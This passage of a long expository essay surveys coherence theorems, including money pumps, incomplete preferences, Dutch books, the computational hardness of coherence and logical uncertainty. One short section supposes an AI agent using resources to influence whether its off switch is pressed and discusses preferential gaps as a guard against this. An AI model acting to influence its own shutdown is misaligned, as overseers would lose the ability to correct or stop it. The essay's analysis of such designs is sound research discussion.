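This pump excludes only a strict reversal of preference. The theorem requires that someone who prefers X to Y still strictly prefers X when both are mixed with the same third lottery, so indifference must be excluded too. To establish this stronger condition, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and a principle about improving one prize in a lottery.

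For continuity, he offers only what he calls almost a money pump. Someone violates this axiom if they would refuse any risk of sudden death, however small, in exchange for a second candy bar. A trader could charge this person a fixed fee to remove a risk of death, however close to zero that risk is. This is not a sure loss, because the person always gets a lower risk of death for the money.

### Must an agent be able to compare everything?

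Completeness is the most contested axiom. An agent can lack a strict preference between two things because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap, meaning it can't rank them. A small improvement breaks indifference, so someone indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. It may not close a gap. In Thornley's example, someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness forbids such gaps, but it doesn't require an agent to have compared every pair in advance. Gustafsson likens a complete agent to a calculator, which can work out any sum on request without storing a list of sums.

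In a simple pump, a trader offers the egg's owner the album for the egg, then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. The owner has no preference against either trade and may end up with the egg again but a dollar poorer. But the owner doesn't have to accept both trades, so the trader can't rely on a profit.

Gustafsson's stronger version does compel a cautious owner. The trader makes these offers in order, and leaves once the owner accepts one:

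1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The owner has no preference between egg and album even with these few dollars taken off, so might accept the fourth offer. Taking the third removes the risk of getting the album at a cost of $1, and gives up nothing the owner likes better. At the second offer, the owner might therefore either pay $2 or get the album. Paying $1 at the start removes the risk of paying $2. A cautious owner accepts the first offer and so pays for an egg they could have kept for free by refusing all four.

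Thornley's defence is a policy of never choosing an option that the agent strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. An owner who has turned down the album for free won't then pay $1 for it, and one who has refused to pay $1 won't pay $2. The policy removes the risk, so the owner has no reason to pay at the start to guard against it.

Thornley also argues that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and reasons backwards. Suppose the agent has rejected X, and the policy then rules out Y because Y is worse than X, leaving only Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. An agent with foresight would have taken X, because both later options were worse.

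The policy conflicts with decision-tree separability because it makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson had already considered a similar rule, under which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He grants that this rule would stop his money pump if rationality required it, but he does not think abandoning the plan is irrational. By the fourth offer the free album has gone, and he regards its loss as a sunk cost. Gustafsson may be right about rationality, but Thornley is asking how advanced AI systems will behave, and for that it is enough that an agent could adopt the policy and would benefit from it.

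Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, full independence and continuity all assume completeness, so much of the case for those axioms fails without it. The pumps against cycles and strict reversals of independence still work without completeness, but an agent can avoid those pumps without having a utility function.

### Committees and markets

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives an example of an agent with gaps in its preferences. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza and two toppings to one, but keeps whichever it has of pepperoni and mushroom. A committee of two members, each with a veto, would behave the same way if one wanted pepperoni and the other wanted mushrooms. The members score plain pizza (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1), with the pepperoni member's score first. The committee accepts a change only if it lowers neither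 score. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, although it may need more members.

His main real-world example is a financial market, which traders can't easily exploit but which has no utility function of its own. What a market will buy depends on how wealth is distributed among its participants, which in turn depends on past trades.

A committee that votes on one trade at a time can still miss an outcome that all its members prefer. Suppose a two-member committee has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for pepperoni, then swap that for a mushroom pizza with extra cheese, which both members would like better than the original. The mushroom lover vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps the plain mushroom pizza. Wentworth returned to the subject in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), this time arguing that members would agree in advance to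 avoid such losses, and that these agreements would tend to make the committee's preferences complete.

If the members of a committee can settle disagreements by lottery, the combinations of expected utility they can reach form a convex set. Any agreement that can't be changed to help one member without hurting another then maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. The proof uses a separating boundary, as the geometric proof of the Dutch book theorem does. A committee that fixed those weights permanently would act as a single utility maximiser.

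But the committee could avoid the loss without fixing any weights. It could compare whole sequences of trades, discard any sequence if another is better for at least one member and equally good for the rest, and choose freely among those left. It would then accept both pizza swaps, but might favour a different member next time. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues formally that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated strategies. A commenter objects that such an agent chooses between incomparable plans when it is switched on, and then acts as if its preferences were complete.

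This objection matters in practice for AI safety. An agent with a lasting preferential gap between having its off switch pressed and having it left alone would use no resources to influence the switch. If the agent settled on a preference at the start, that protection could disappear. Proposals to build AI systems with such gaps were still appearing in September 2025.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

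Even an agent that satisfies all four axioms might not pursue anything we would recognise as a goal. Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to every history in which the robot does exactly what its program dictates and 0 to all others. The same construction works for any program.

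It would also excuse the academic, who might value a round of contract swaps for its own sake and think it worth $60. Gustafsson avoids this by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of decision. Money pump arguments therefore depend on an assumption about what agents may reasonably care about.

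*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that there is pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, not that such behaviour is logically necessary. An agent that already cares about certain outcomes but pursues them inconsistently can get more of what it wants by becoming consistent.

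This leaves open why an AI system would care about outcomes. One answer is that developers train it to. Training that rewards a system for its results will penalise strategies that waste resources by going in circles. In a comment on Thornley's post, Shah agreed that there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI, but said they have to be made separately because the coherence theorems don't supply them.

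### What this means for a predictor

A predictor can have inexploitable prices without preferring any outcome to another. Suppose it prices rain at 0.3, and a family planning a picnic gives a dry picnic a utility of 10, a wet one 0 and lunch indoors 6. Eating outside has an expected utility of 7, so they should go ahead. If the price were 0.5, the expected utility would be 5 and they should stay in. A farmer hoping for rain could use the same prices to make quite different decisions. The utilities come from the family and the farmer, and trading against the predictor would not reveal them.

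Calling something a sure loss requires a standard for what counts as a loss. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms provide this standard for an agent. For a predictor, we provide it by stipulating that each dollar counts equally. We use the dollars to keep score, and the predictor doesn't have to want them.

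## Why a reasoner with limited computation cannot be fully coherent

By the Dutch book theorem, a coherent predictor must assign a price of 1 to every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Only a logically omniscient predictor could be sure of doing this. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A coherent predictor never prices a statement above anything that statement implies, so it must then be as sure of the claim about π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

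Suppose a predictor prices a share in "1 + 1 = 2" at a dollar and a share in "the digit is 7" at 10 cents, because there are ten possible digits. If the digit is 7, a trader who has calculated it can buy the second share and sell the first. Both shares pay a dollar in every logically possible world, so knowing this one logical fact that the predictor lacks guarantees the trader a profit of 90 cents.

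Garrabrant and colleagues contrast uncertainty about the digit with uncertainty about a coin toss that we didn't see. We could eventually work out the digit by thinking longer, but not how the coin landed. Standard probability theory allows uncertainty about the toss but not about the digit.

One remedy is to count more worlds as possible. A price of 0.1 is coherent if we let the digit take any value and require only that "and", "or" and "not" keep their usual meanings. But the predictor must still recognise every tautology and contradiction formed with those three words, which is also hard.

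### Checking a finite list of prices

We can form up to 2ⁿ worlds from n basic statements, so 50 statements can give more than a quadrillion. A computer could in principle go through them all to check whether a list of prices is coherent. Computer scientists call the problem of checking this probabilistic satisfiability.

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who thinks that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes. Each gene is found in 60% of patients. For a randomly chosen patient, the price is therefore 0.6 for each gene, from the data, and 1 for each of "gene 1 or gene 2", "gene 1 or gene 3" and "gene 2 or gene 3", from the doctor's theory. Any five of these six prices are coherent, so a predictor that checked only small groups of prices would find nothing wrong. All six together are incoherent, because the data imply an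 average of 1.8 genes per patient and the theory requires at least 2. A trader can exploit this by buying one share in each gene and selling one share in each pair.

| Genes present | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader receives for the pair shares | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Trader pays for the gene shares | −1.80 | −1.80 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| Trader collects on the gene shares | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
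| Trader pays out on the pair shares | 0 | −2.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Trader keeps | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) proved that deciding whether such prices are coherent is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the question. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

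If k prices are coherent, a list of at most k + 1 worlds with their probabilities is enough to certify it. The worlds' probabilities have to satisfy k + 1 equations, one for each price and one that makes them sum to 1. If more than k + 1 worlds have positive probability, there are more unknowns than equations, so we can shift probability among those worlds without changing any price or the total. We continue in the same direction until one world's probability reaches zero, drop that world, and repeat until at most k + 1 remain. For 20 prices on statements about 300 genes, the certificate lists at most 21 worlds instead of all 2³⁰⁰, which would be far too many. To check it, a computer works out which statements are true in each listed world and adds up the probabilities to see whether they match the prices and sum to 1.

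Deciding whether a set of prices is coherent is as hard as any problem in NP, even when every price is 1. In that case, the prices are coherent exactly when some world makes all the statements true. Deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that coherence is hard to check even when each statement combines at most two basic ones, although ordinary satisfiability is easy in that case. Their proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network red, green or blue so that no two linked points match. They set a price of 1/3 on each colour at each point, and a price of 1 on each rule that forbids a point from having two colours or linked points from sharing one. If these prices are coherent, every world with positive probability is a correct colouring. Conversely, if a correct colouring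 exists, the prices are coherent, because rotating its colours gives two more correct colourings, and assigning each of the three a probability of 1/3 produces exactly these prices.

These results concern prices that someone has already posted. Producing coherent prices from scratch can be easy. A predictor could treat every basic statement as false and price all combinations to match, but those prices would be useless. Producing coherent prices becomes hard when they must also fit what the predictor knows, such as a list of established rules about genes, because finding even one world that fits all the rules is again the satisfiability problem.

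### Arithmetic has no such shortcut

In arithmetic, no algorithm can compute coherent prices, even useless ones. *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* defines coherence relative to a theory, such as the standard axioms for whole numbers. Prices are coherent if the prices of any statements s₁, …, sₖ sum to 1 whenever the theory proves that exactly one of them is true.

Whether a single price meets this definition is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. A price of 1/2 for a statement φ is coherent exactly when the axioms neither prove nor refute φ. Suppose an algorithm could check this. If its output was "incoherent", a search through all possible proofs would eventually find a proof of φ or of its negation. If its output was "coherent", we would know that φ had no proof. We could therefore decide which statements are provable, and logicians showed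 in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for arithmetic.

No algorithm can produce a coherent price for every arithmetical statement, either. If one could, we could go through the statements in order and add each one or its negation to a list, always choosing an option that kept the probability of the whole list above zero. This would give us a program that generates a complete and consistent set of arithmetical statements including the axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, shows that no such program exists.

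A program can still revise its prices every day so that they approach coherent ones. Prices are computably approximable if some program's successive estimates converge to them, even if the program can never compute how close its current estimate is.

### The Sawin–Demski result

Some attractive properties conflict even for prices that a program only approaches in the limit. In July 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski found such a conflict at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. It involves four properties:

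1. Computable approximability: a program's estimates converge to the prices.
2. Weak coherence: in the limit, the prices of a statement and its negation sum to 1, and no statement has a higher price than something it implies.
3. Gaifman inductivity: the price of a true universal statement approaches 1 as the predictor sees more and more of its instances. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed this in 1964. It applies to statements whose every instance a computer can check, known as Π₁ statements. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.
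4. Non-dogmatism: the predictor reserves extreme prices for statements that it can prove or refute.

Read strictly, non-dogmatism conflicts with Gaifman inductivity because Gödel showed that some true Π₁ statements have no proof. Sawin and Demski's result is more troubling because it affects even the weaker demand that true statements shouldn't end up with prices near 0. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), the other three properties force the limiting prices of some short, true Π₂ statements to be arbitrarily low. A Π₂ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that …", as in the twin prime conjecture that beyond every number there is a pair of primes differing by 2.

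We can show the conflict by using Gödel's method of self-reference to write an arithmetical statement S about its own price. S is equivalent to "for every n, there is a day after day n on which the price of S is below 1/n". Suppose S is false. Then for some n, the price of S is at least 1/n on every day after day n. This claim is a true Π₁ statement, so its price approaches 1 by Gaifman inductivity. The claim implies that S is false, so the price of S must approach 0 by weak coherence. That contradicts the price staying at or above 1/n, so S must be true. The price of S therefore falls below 1/n for every n, and its limiting price is 0 even though S is true.

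A theory of uncertain mathematical reasoning therefore has to give something up. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a distribution that satisfies Gaifman inductivity but has no computable approximation. Garrabrant and colleagues instead gave up Gaifman inductivity, so their predictor doesn't always become certain of a true generalisation, however many examples it checks. This is reasonable because if the axioms can't prove Goldbach's conjecture, they are consistent with a counterexample larger than every ordinary number, and a cautious predictor will give that possibility some probability.

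### Weaker standards proposed before 2016

Good's 1950 proposal was a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested another, which requires a price of 1 only for statements the person knows to be logical truths. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π may then price a bet that it is 7 at 0.1. But Hacking's rule also allows a price of 0.99. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rules until a statement is proved does not specify how to price it before then.

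The statistician Leonard Savage addressed that question the same year. He wanted to extend probability theory to account for the effort of thinking and to assign sensible probabilities to facts nobody has worked out, such as 0.1 for each possible value of a remote digit of π. He described what such a theory should do but gave no program for doing it.

Other philosophers came to the problem through the history of science. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's theory of gravity explained it, and physicists counted the anomaly as strong support for the theory. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E supports a theory T if P(T | E), the probability of T given E, is greater than P(T). But if E is already known, P(E) is 1, so P(T | E) equals P(T) and E gives no support. Clark Glymour raised this puzzle, which became known as the problem of old evidence,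 in 1980.

Daniel Garber replied in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience* (1983) that what scientists discover in such cases is a logical connection between T and E. This can be news only to someone who isn't logically omniscient. Garber therefore added a new basic statement "A ⊢ B", read as "A implies B", for every pair of statements A and B in a simple language. A person may give this statement any probability from 0 to 1, subject to one condition:

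P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B).

The condition ensures that someone certain of both A and "A ⊢ B" is also certain of B. Learning that T implies E can now raise the probability of T.

Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, thought the general strategy was sound but Garber's version was inadequate. Garber had acknowledged that his condition doesn't determine what "⊢" means, since it would also hold if "A ⊢ B" meant "A and B". Garber's reasoners must still know everything that follows from "and", "or" and "not" alone, so they face the same NP-complete problem. Eells also found flaws in Hacking's proposal and called for a weaker Dutch book standard. Like Savage, he gave requirements for a solution but no program that met them.

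*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) gives a procedure for assigning probabilities to logical statements. It draws sentences at random, with each extra symbol in a sentence's encoding halving its chance of being drawn. It skips any sentence that contradicts those already kept or follows from them, and continues until none are left. A statement's probability is the chance that a run makes it true. Each run settles every statement without contradiction and so selects one world, which makes the probabilities coherent. Jeremy Hahn compared this procedure with the proposal by Hutter and colleagues and considered Demski's the closest to satisfactory.

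No program can carry out this procedure exactly, because it would have to recognise every contradiction. Demski showed that a program can approximate the probabilities, but coherence in the limit places little restriction on prices along the way. For example, while a slow program that outputs a single number is still running, a predictor could price both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" at 1 and still be coherent in the limit. A trader who notices that the two statements exclude each other can sell one share of each for a total of 2 dollars and pay out at most 1 dollar. Convergence also doesn't require the predictor to learn from experience. If a quarter of similar statements have turned out true, 0.25 is a sensible price for the next one, but a predictor can ignore this for any finite time and still converge.

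### Finding the winning book

The trader who exploited the predictor's price for a bet on a digit of π had to calculate the digit first, and may have had no faster way to do so than the predictor had.

Exploiting a finite list of prices also takes computation. A Dutch book against k prices consists of only k holdings, but to be sure that it wins in every world, the trader has to find the world where it does worst. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that this amounts to another NP-complete problem, maximum satisfiability, in which each statement has a weight and the goal is to find the largest total weight of statements that can be true together. Coherent prices always have a certificate of their coherence that a computer can check quickly, but most computer scientists doubt that every Dutch book has a similar certificate showing that it wins in every world.

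In arithmetic, a trader can eventually find any Dutch book by searching through proofs, but no algorithm can calculate an upper limit on how long the search will take. The predictor can use the same time to search for proofs and correct its prices. It may therefore be incoherent every day without giving a lasting profit to any trader with limited computing time.

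## Allowing small losses, limited books and price spreads

The classical standard classifies prices only as coherent or incoherent. Rounding coherent probabilities to either ten decimal places or two can make them incoherent. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask whether the results are equally defective. A bounded predictor needs a standard that distinguishes such cases. We can tolerate small losses, restrict the trader to books on a few statements, or let the predictor charge more for a share than it would pay for one.

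### Measuring a loss

Because a trader can enlarge any Dutch book at will, we measure the fault in the prices by dividing the profit by the size of the book. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, compare several ways of doing this. The simplest divides by the total stake, which for our purposes is the number of shares traded, counting sales and purchases alike. The incoherence of n prices is then the largest profit that a trader can guarantee per share:

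Inc(p) is the maximum, over all books x with |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1, of the minimum of G(W) over all worlds W.

If "rain" and "no rain" are both priced at 0.6, the trader sells half a share of each and keeps 10 cents, so the incoherence is 0.1.

Schervish and colleagues also considered dividing the guaranteed loss by what the predictor could lose on each bet taken separately. This gives odd results when a single price is at fault. A predictor that buys a share in a logical falsehood is certain to lose whatever it paid, so the ratio is 1 whether it paid 1 cent or 99. The loss per share is 0.01 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

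Incoherence can also be described without trading, as the smallest d for which we can make the prices p coherent by changing each by at most d. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a game to prove that the two descriptions are equivalent. The trader chooses a book x, and an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the worlds. If q is the list of coherent prices that match this distribution, the trader's expected gain is x·(q − p).

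If the trader chooses first, the opponent will put all the probability on the world where the book does worst, so the most the trader can secure is Inc(p). If the opponent chooses first, the trader will put the whole stake on the statement with the largest gap between q and p, and gain that gap. The opponent therefore picks the coherent prices q that make the largest gap as small as possible, and that minimum is d. The gain is linear in each side's choice, and each side's options form a closed, bounded, convex set. By the minimax theorem, the order of play then makes no difference, so Inc(p) = d.

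For example, suppose that in the election "red wins" now costs 0.4, "blue wins" 0.5 and "red or blue wins" 0.8, where the third price should be 0.9. The trader makes the same three trades as before, each for a third of a share, and gains (0.9 − 0.8)/3, or about 0.0333, in every world. Repairing the prices means closing a gap of 0.1 by changing three numbers, so at least one must change by a third of the gap, or about 0.0333. Changing them to 0.3667, 0.4667 and 0.8333 achieves this minimum.

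Computer scientists had meanwhile been measuring how much an inconsistent database of probabilities would have to change to become consistent. *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) showed that several of these measures matched the philosophers' measures of betting losses. The table applies these results to prices of 0.6 and 0.6, where selling one share of each earns the trader 20 cents.

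| The 20 cents divided by | Result | Repair it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Total shares traded (2) | 0.10 | Largest change to any one price |
| Largest holding of any one share (1) | 0.20 | Smallest total change to the prices |
| Predictor's possible losses on each bet, added up ($1.20) | 0.167 | Proportional cut in each price, from 0.6 to 0.5 |
| Trader's possible losses on each bet, added up ($0.80) | 0.25 | Proportional rise in the implied price of each opposite, from 0.4 to 0.5 |

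The second row adapts a proposal by the philosopher Julia Staffel, who allowed the trader to buy one share of a statement, sell one or do neither. De Bona and Finger found that a trader restricted in this way cannot exploit some incoherent prices, so they allowed fractions of a share.

The choice between these measures matters most for large books. Suppose a predictor prices every ticket in a million-ticket lottery at 0, although one must win. A trader can take all the tickets for free and collect a dollar. The loss per share is only a millionth of a dollar, which almost any tolerance would allow, but under a cap of one share per ticket the predictor still loses a full dollar. Similarly, a predictor that prices both rain and no rain at 0.6 has the same loss per share whether it does so in a hundred cities or one.

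A small tolerance also rules out ordinary uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a price of 0.1 for that statement has an incoherence of 0.9, even if 0.1 was a sensible price before anyone had calculated the digit.

Seidenfeld and colleagues nevertheless use the measure to answer Savage's question about how someone can learn from calculation. A point drawn at random from a circle has probability 2/π of landing in the largest square that fits inside the circle. Someone who knows only a few digits of π could start with belief spread evenly over all possible values of this probability, then draw points and update on how many land in the square. The starting beliefs are incoherent because 2/π is a fixed number. As the points accumulate, the beliefs almost surely settle on the right value, and the incoherence falls to zero. The example shows that a reasoner can start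 from incoherent beliefs and still learn by Bayes's rule, although settling even the sixth decimal digit of π this way would take hundreds of trillions of points.

### Why less incoherence is better

A reasoner who can't reach coherence needs some reason to move towards it. In 2017 De Bona and Staffel argued in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. The geometric proof of the Dutch book theorem gives a simple case, with its nearest coherent point p* and winning book x = p* − p. If we move the prices a fraction λ of the way to p*, the total Brier score in world W improves by

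2λG(W) − λ²|x|².

Since G(W) is at least |x|², the improvement is at least λ(2 − λ)|x|², which is positive when 0 < λ ≤ 1. For the election prices, going halfway improves the score by 0.0025 whoever wins, and going all the way improves it by 0.0033.

The same move protects the predictor from traders. Suppose some coherent list q lies within d of p on every statement. Then the point halfway between q and p* is also coherent, and it lies within d/2 of the new prices, which are halfway between p and p*. The move therefore cuts the guaranteed profit per share by at least half.

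Other ways of becoming coherent carry no such guarantee. Moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.9 for "rain" and 0.1 for "no rain" removes all the incoherence, but on a dry day it raises the total Brier score from 0.52 to 1.62. A less incoherent predictor can therefore be less accurate than a more incoherent one. Its lower incoherence shows only that it has missed a smaller guaranteed improvement, because |x|² is the largest improvement in the total Brier score that any change of prices can guarantee. The mathematics doesn't settle whether this makes its beliefs better.

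Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, doubts that exposure to Dutch books is a good measure of how useful beliefs are in practice. For example, a family planning a picnic may need only a price for a bet on rain, and will never meet a trader who combines that bet with others.

Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that updating by Bayes's rule can make an incoherent person more incoherent, depending on what they happen to observe. Suppose someone prices "storm with hail" at 0.02, "storm without hail" at 0.02 and "storm" at 0.05. The incoherence is 0.0033. If a storm arrives, Bayes's rule divides the first two prices by 0.05, giving 0.4 each. They should now sum to 1, so the incoherence rises to 0.1. If no storm arrives, all three prices fall to 0 and the incoherence disappears.

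### Books on a few statements

Measuring incoherence exactly is at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of checking coherence. De Bona and Finger report that linear programming methods can handle thousands of prices in practice, but no known method is fast in every case. We can reduce the work by restricting the trader to books on at most k statements. Incₖ denotes the largest profit per share that such a trader can guarantee.

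A group of k statements has at most 2ᵏ combinations of truth values, and n statements contain at most nᵏ groups of size k. For fixed k, a computer can therefore check every group in time polynomial in n. This is practical only when k is small, because a hundred statements contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, but more than 17 trillion groups of ten.

The calculation assumes that we already know which combinations of truth values are possible within each group. In mathematics, that can be too much to assume. A trader who knows that a particular digit of π must be 7 can exploit a predictor who is unsure of it by betting on that one statement. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint from September, therefore admits only groups that fit a fixed list of logical rules, such as those for "not" and "and". The trader can exploit a violation of one of these rules but cannot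 use the result of a long calculation.

Prices can be coherent in every pair but incoherent as a set. Suppose a predictor prices "rain with wind" at 0.5, "rain without wind" at 0.5 and "rain" at 0.8. The first two prices are coherent with each other because rain could be certain, and each is coherent with the price of "rain" because the other kind of rain could have probability 0.3. But the first two together imply a price of 1 for "rain". A trader who sells one share of each kind of rain and buys one share of "rain" makes 20 cents in every world.

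De Bona and Finger use these prices to show how hard it is to locate an inconsistency. If the price of "rain with wind" rises to 0.51, the prices of the two kinds of rain add up to 1.01. These two prices are then incoherent by themselves, and they form the only incoherent group that becomes coherent when any one price is removed. The price of "rain" is outside this group, but removing it still lowers the guaranteed profit per share from 0.07 to 0.005. As the price of "rain with wind" falls back towards 0.5, the profit without "rain" shrinks to zero, although the three prices together remain badly incoherent. De Bona and Finger prove that any measure of incoherence that disregards every statement outside such minimal groups must either miss some incoherence or jump suddenly as prices change.

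For any fixed limit on the size of books, some incoherent prices pass every check within the limit. The doctor's six prices for genes pass every check on five statements but fail the check on all six. If every ticket in a million-ticket lottery is priced at 0, the prices pass every check that leaves out even one ticket, because that ticket could be the winner.

Dragonevskiy's "ladder theorem" describes what a predictor gains as k increases:

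1. Incₖ is the largest incoherence of any permitted group of at most k statements. It therefore equals the largest price change needed when we repair each group separately.
2. Inc₂ ≤ Inc₃ ≤ … ≤ Inc, because a trader who may use larger books can still use the smaller ones.
3. For fixed k, checking whether Incₖ is below a given tolerance takes polynomial time, while checking full coherence is NP-complete.

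The first part follows from applying the minimax argument to each group. The prices that pass at level k form a convex set that contains all the coherent prices and usually some incoherent ones. Researchers in optimisation call such a set a relaxation, because it enforces only some of the original constraints. Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams described a well-known hierarchy of relaxations in 1990. Dragonevskiy claims only the correspondence between levels of relaxation and limited traders as new, not the geometry. The preprint has had no outside peer review, but the theorem is a short consequence of established results.

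A predictor can become more accurate even by passing at a low level. Moving to the nearest coherent point improves the Brier score because the coherent set is convex and contains every world, and each relaxation is also such a set. A predictor with pairwise inconsistencies will therefore improve its Brier score, however the world turns out, by moving to the nearest prices that pass every pairwise check.

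Local checks also limit how quickly confidence can fall along a chain of reasoning. Let a statement's doubt be 1 minus its price, and suppose that in each step the doubt about the conclusion exceeds the total doubt about the premises by at most δ. Suppose also that δ is 0.005, the chain starts from a statement priced at 1, and each step uses the previous conclusion and one new premise priced at 0.99. Each step then adds at most 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 to the doubt. After 20 steps the doubt is at most 0.3, so the final price is at least 0.7. After 67 steps the upper bound on doubt exceeds 1, so it no longer restricts the price.

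### Pseudodistributions

Computer scientists have a stronger kind of relaxation that also takes polynomial time at each fixed level. A pseudodistribution assigns weights to worlds that sum to 1, as probabilities do, but some of the weights may be negative. At degree d, where d is even, the square of any polynomial in the truth values of degree at most d/2 must have a weighted average of at least 0 over all the worlds. In market terms, this forbids a negative price for a payoff equal to such a square, which can never be negative. Dragonevskiy says that Boaz Barak and David Steurer used pseudodistributions in 2014 to represent the beliefs of a Bayesian with limited computing power.

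Suppose three judges each vote yes or no, and a predictor sets the same price D on each pair of judges disagreeing. At most two of the three pairs can disagree, so D must be at most 2/3 to be coherent. Checking only two of the prices at a time would allow even D = 1, because any two of the pairs can disagree at once.

For the test at degree 2, let a, b and c be the three votes, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The square (a + b + c)² equals 3 + 2(ab + ac + bc). Each product is −1 when the two judges disagree and +1 when they agree, so its average is 1 − 2D. The average of the square is therefore 9 − 12D, which is negative if D is above 3/4. The test rejects a price of 1 but accepts 3/4, which is still too high. One pseudodistribution with D = 3/4 gives each of the six split votes a weight of 3/16 and each of the two unanimous votes a weight of −1/16. Testing squares of higher degree would expose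 the negative weights but take more computation.

### Separate buying and selling prices

The predictor can also protect itself by declining some trades. In Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities, it quotes a lower price l at which it will buy a share and an upper price u at which it will sell one, and it refuses to trade at prices in between.

These quotes avoid sure loss if no finite book traded at them wins in every world. This is true exactly when we can choose one price between l and u for each statement so that the chosen prices are coherent. If such prices exist, a trader has no Dutch book at them, and therefore none at the quotes, where the trader's terms are no better. Otherwise, the box of prices between the quotes doesn't touch the convex hull of the worlds, so a flat boundary separates the two sets and gives the trader a winning book, as in the proof for single prices.

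Suppose a predictor buys at d below each of the election prices 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and sells at d above. It avoids sure loss exactly when some coherent list of prices lies within d of the original ones, so d must be at least 0.0333. A predictor's incoherence is therefore the smallest fee per share that would eliminate the trader's guaranteed profit.

Quotes on some statements also limit the probabilities of others. The natural extension of a set of quotes gives each further statement its lowest and highest probability under any distribution consistent with those quotes. Suppose a predictor quotes 0.35 to 0.40 for "red wins" and 0.45 to 0.50 for "blue wins". The natural extension for "red or blue wins" is then 0.80 to 0.90. If the predictor offered to sell a "red or blue" share for 0.75, a trader could buy it, sell the predictor a "red" share and a "blue" share for a total of 0.80, and keep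 5 cents. A selling price of 0.95 would be safe but pointless, because a trader could buy the two separate shares for 0.90.

A predictor can avoid sure loss without knowing anything. If it quotes 0 to 1 for every statement, every coherent list of prices fits between its quotes, and a trader who buys at 1 or sells at 0 can never gain. But the natural extension of these quotes is also 0 to 1 for any statement whose truth is open, so they give no guidance. For the family whose picnic is worth 10 if dry and 0 if wet, the expected utility of eating outside could be anything from 0 to 10. Even a spread of 0.3 to 0.5 for rain leaves the expected utility between 5 and 7, so the family still can't tell whether eating indoors, with a utility of 6, would be better.

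Avoiding sure loss gives a predictor no reason to narrow its spread. In a preprint, Dragonevskiy proposes rewarding accurate forecasts, which favours narrow spreads, while letting bettors punish precision that the evidence doesn't support. Dragonevskiy conjectures, but doesn't prove, that the two pressures would balance at a spread that reflects the predictor's real uncertainty.

Spreads don't remove the computational difficulty either, since a predictor with single prices is the case in which l equals u. In mathematics, a spread that contains neither 0 nor 1 also exposes the predictor to a sure loss. For example, if it quotes 0.05 to 0.15 for the statement that the digit of π is a 7, there is a bet that it is certain to lose, whether or not the digit is a 7. Until the predictor has worked out the digit, the only quote it can know to be safe is 0 to 1.

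## Forecasting one event at a time against known betting strategies

A predictor can quote a single price for each event, without a spread, and still stop a trader from growing rich, provided it knows how the trader's stake depends on the price. This works for a series of events, such as daily rain, that each settle before the next one begins.

### The game

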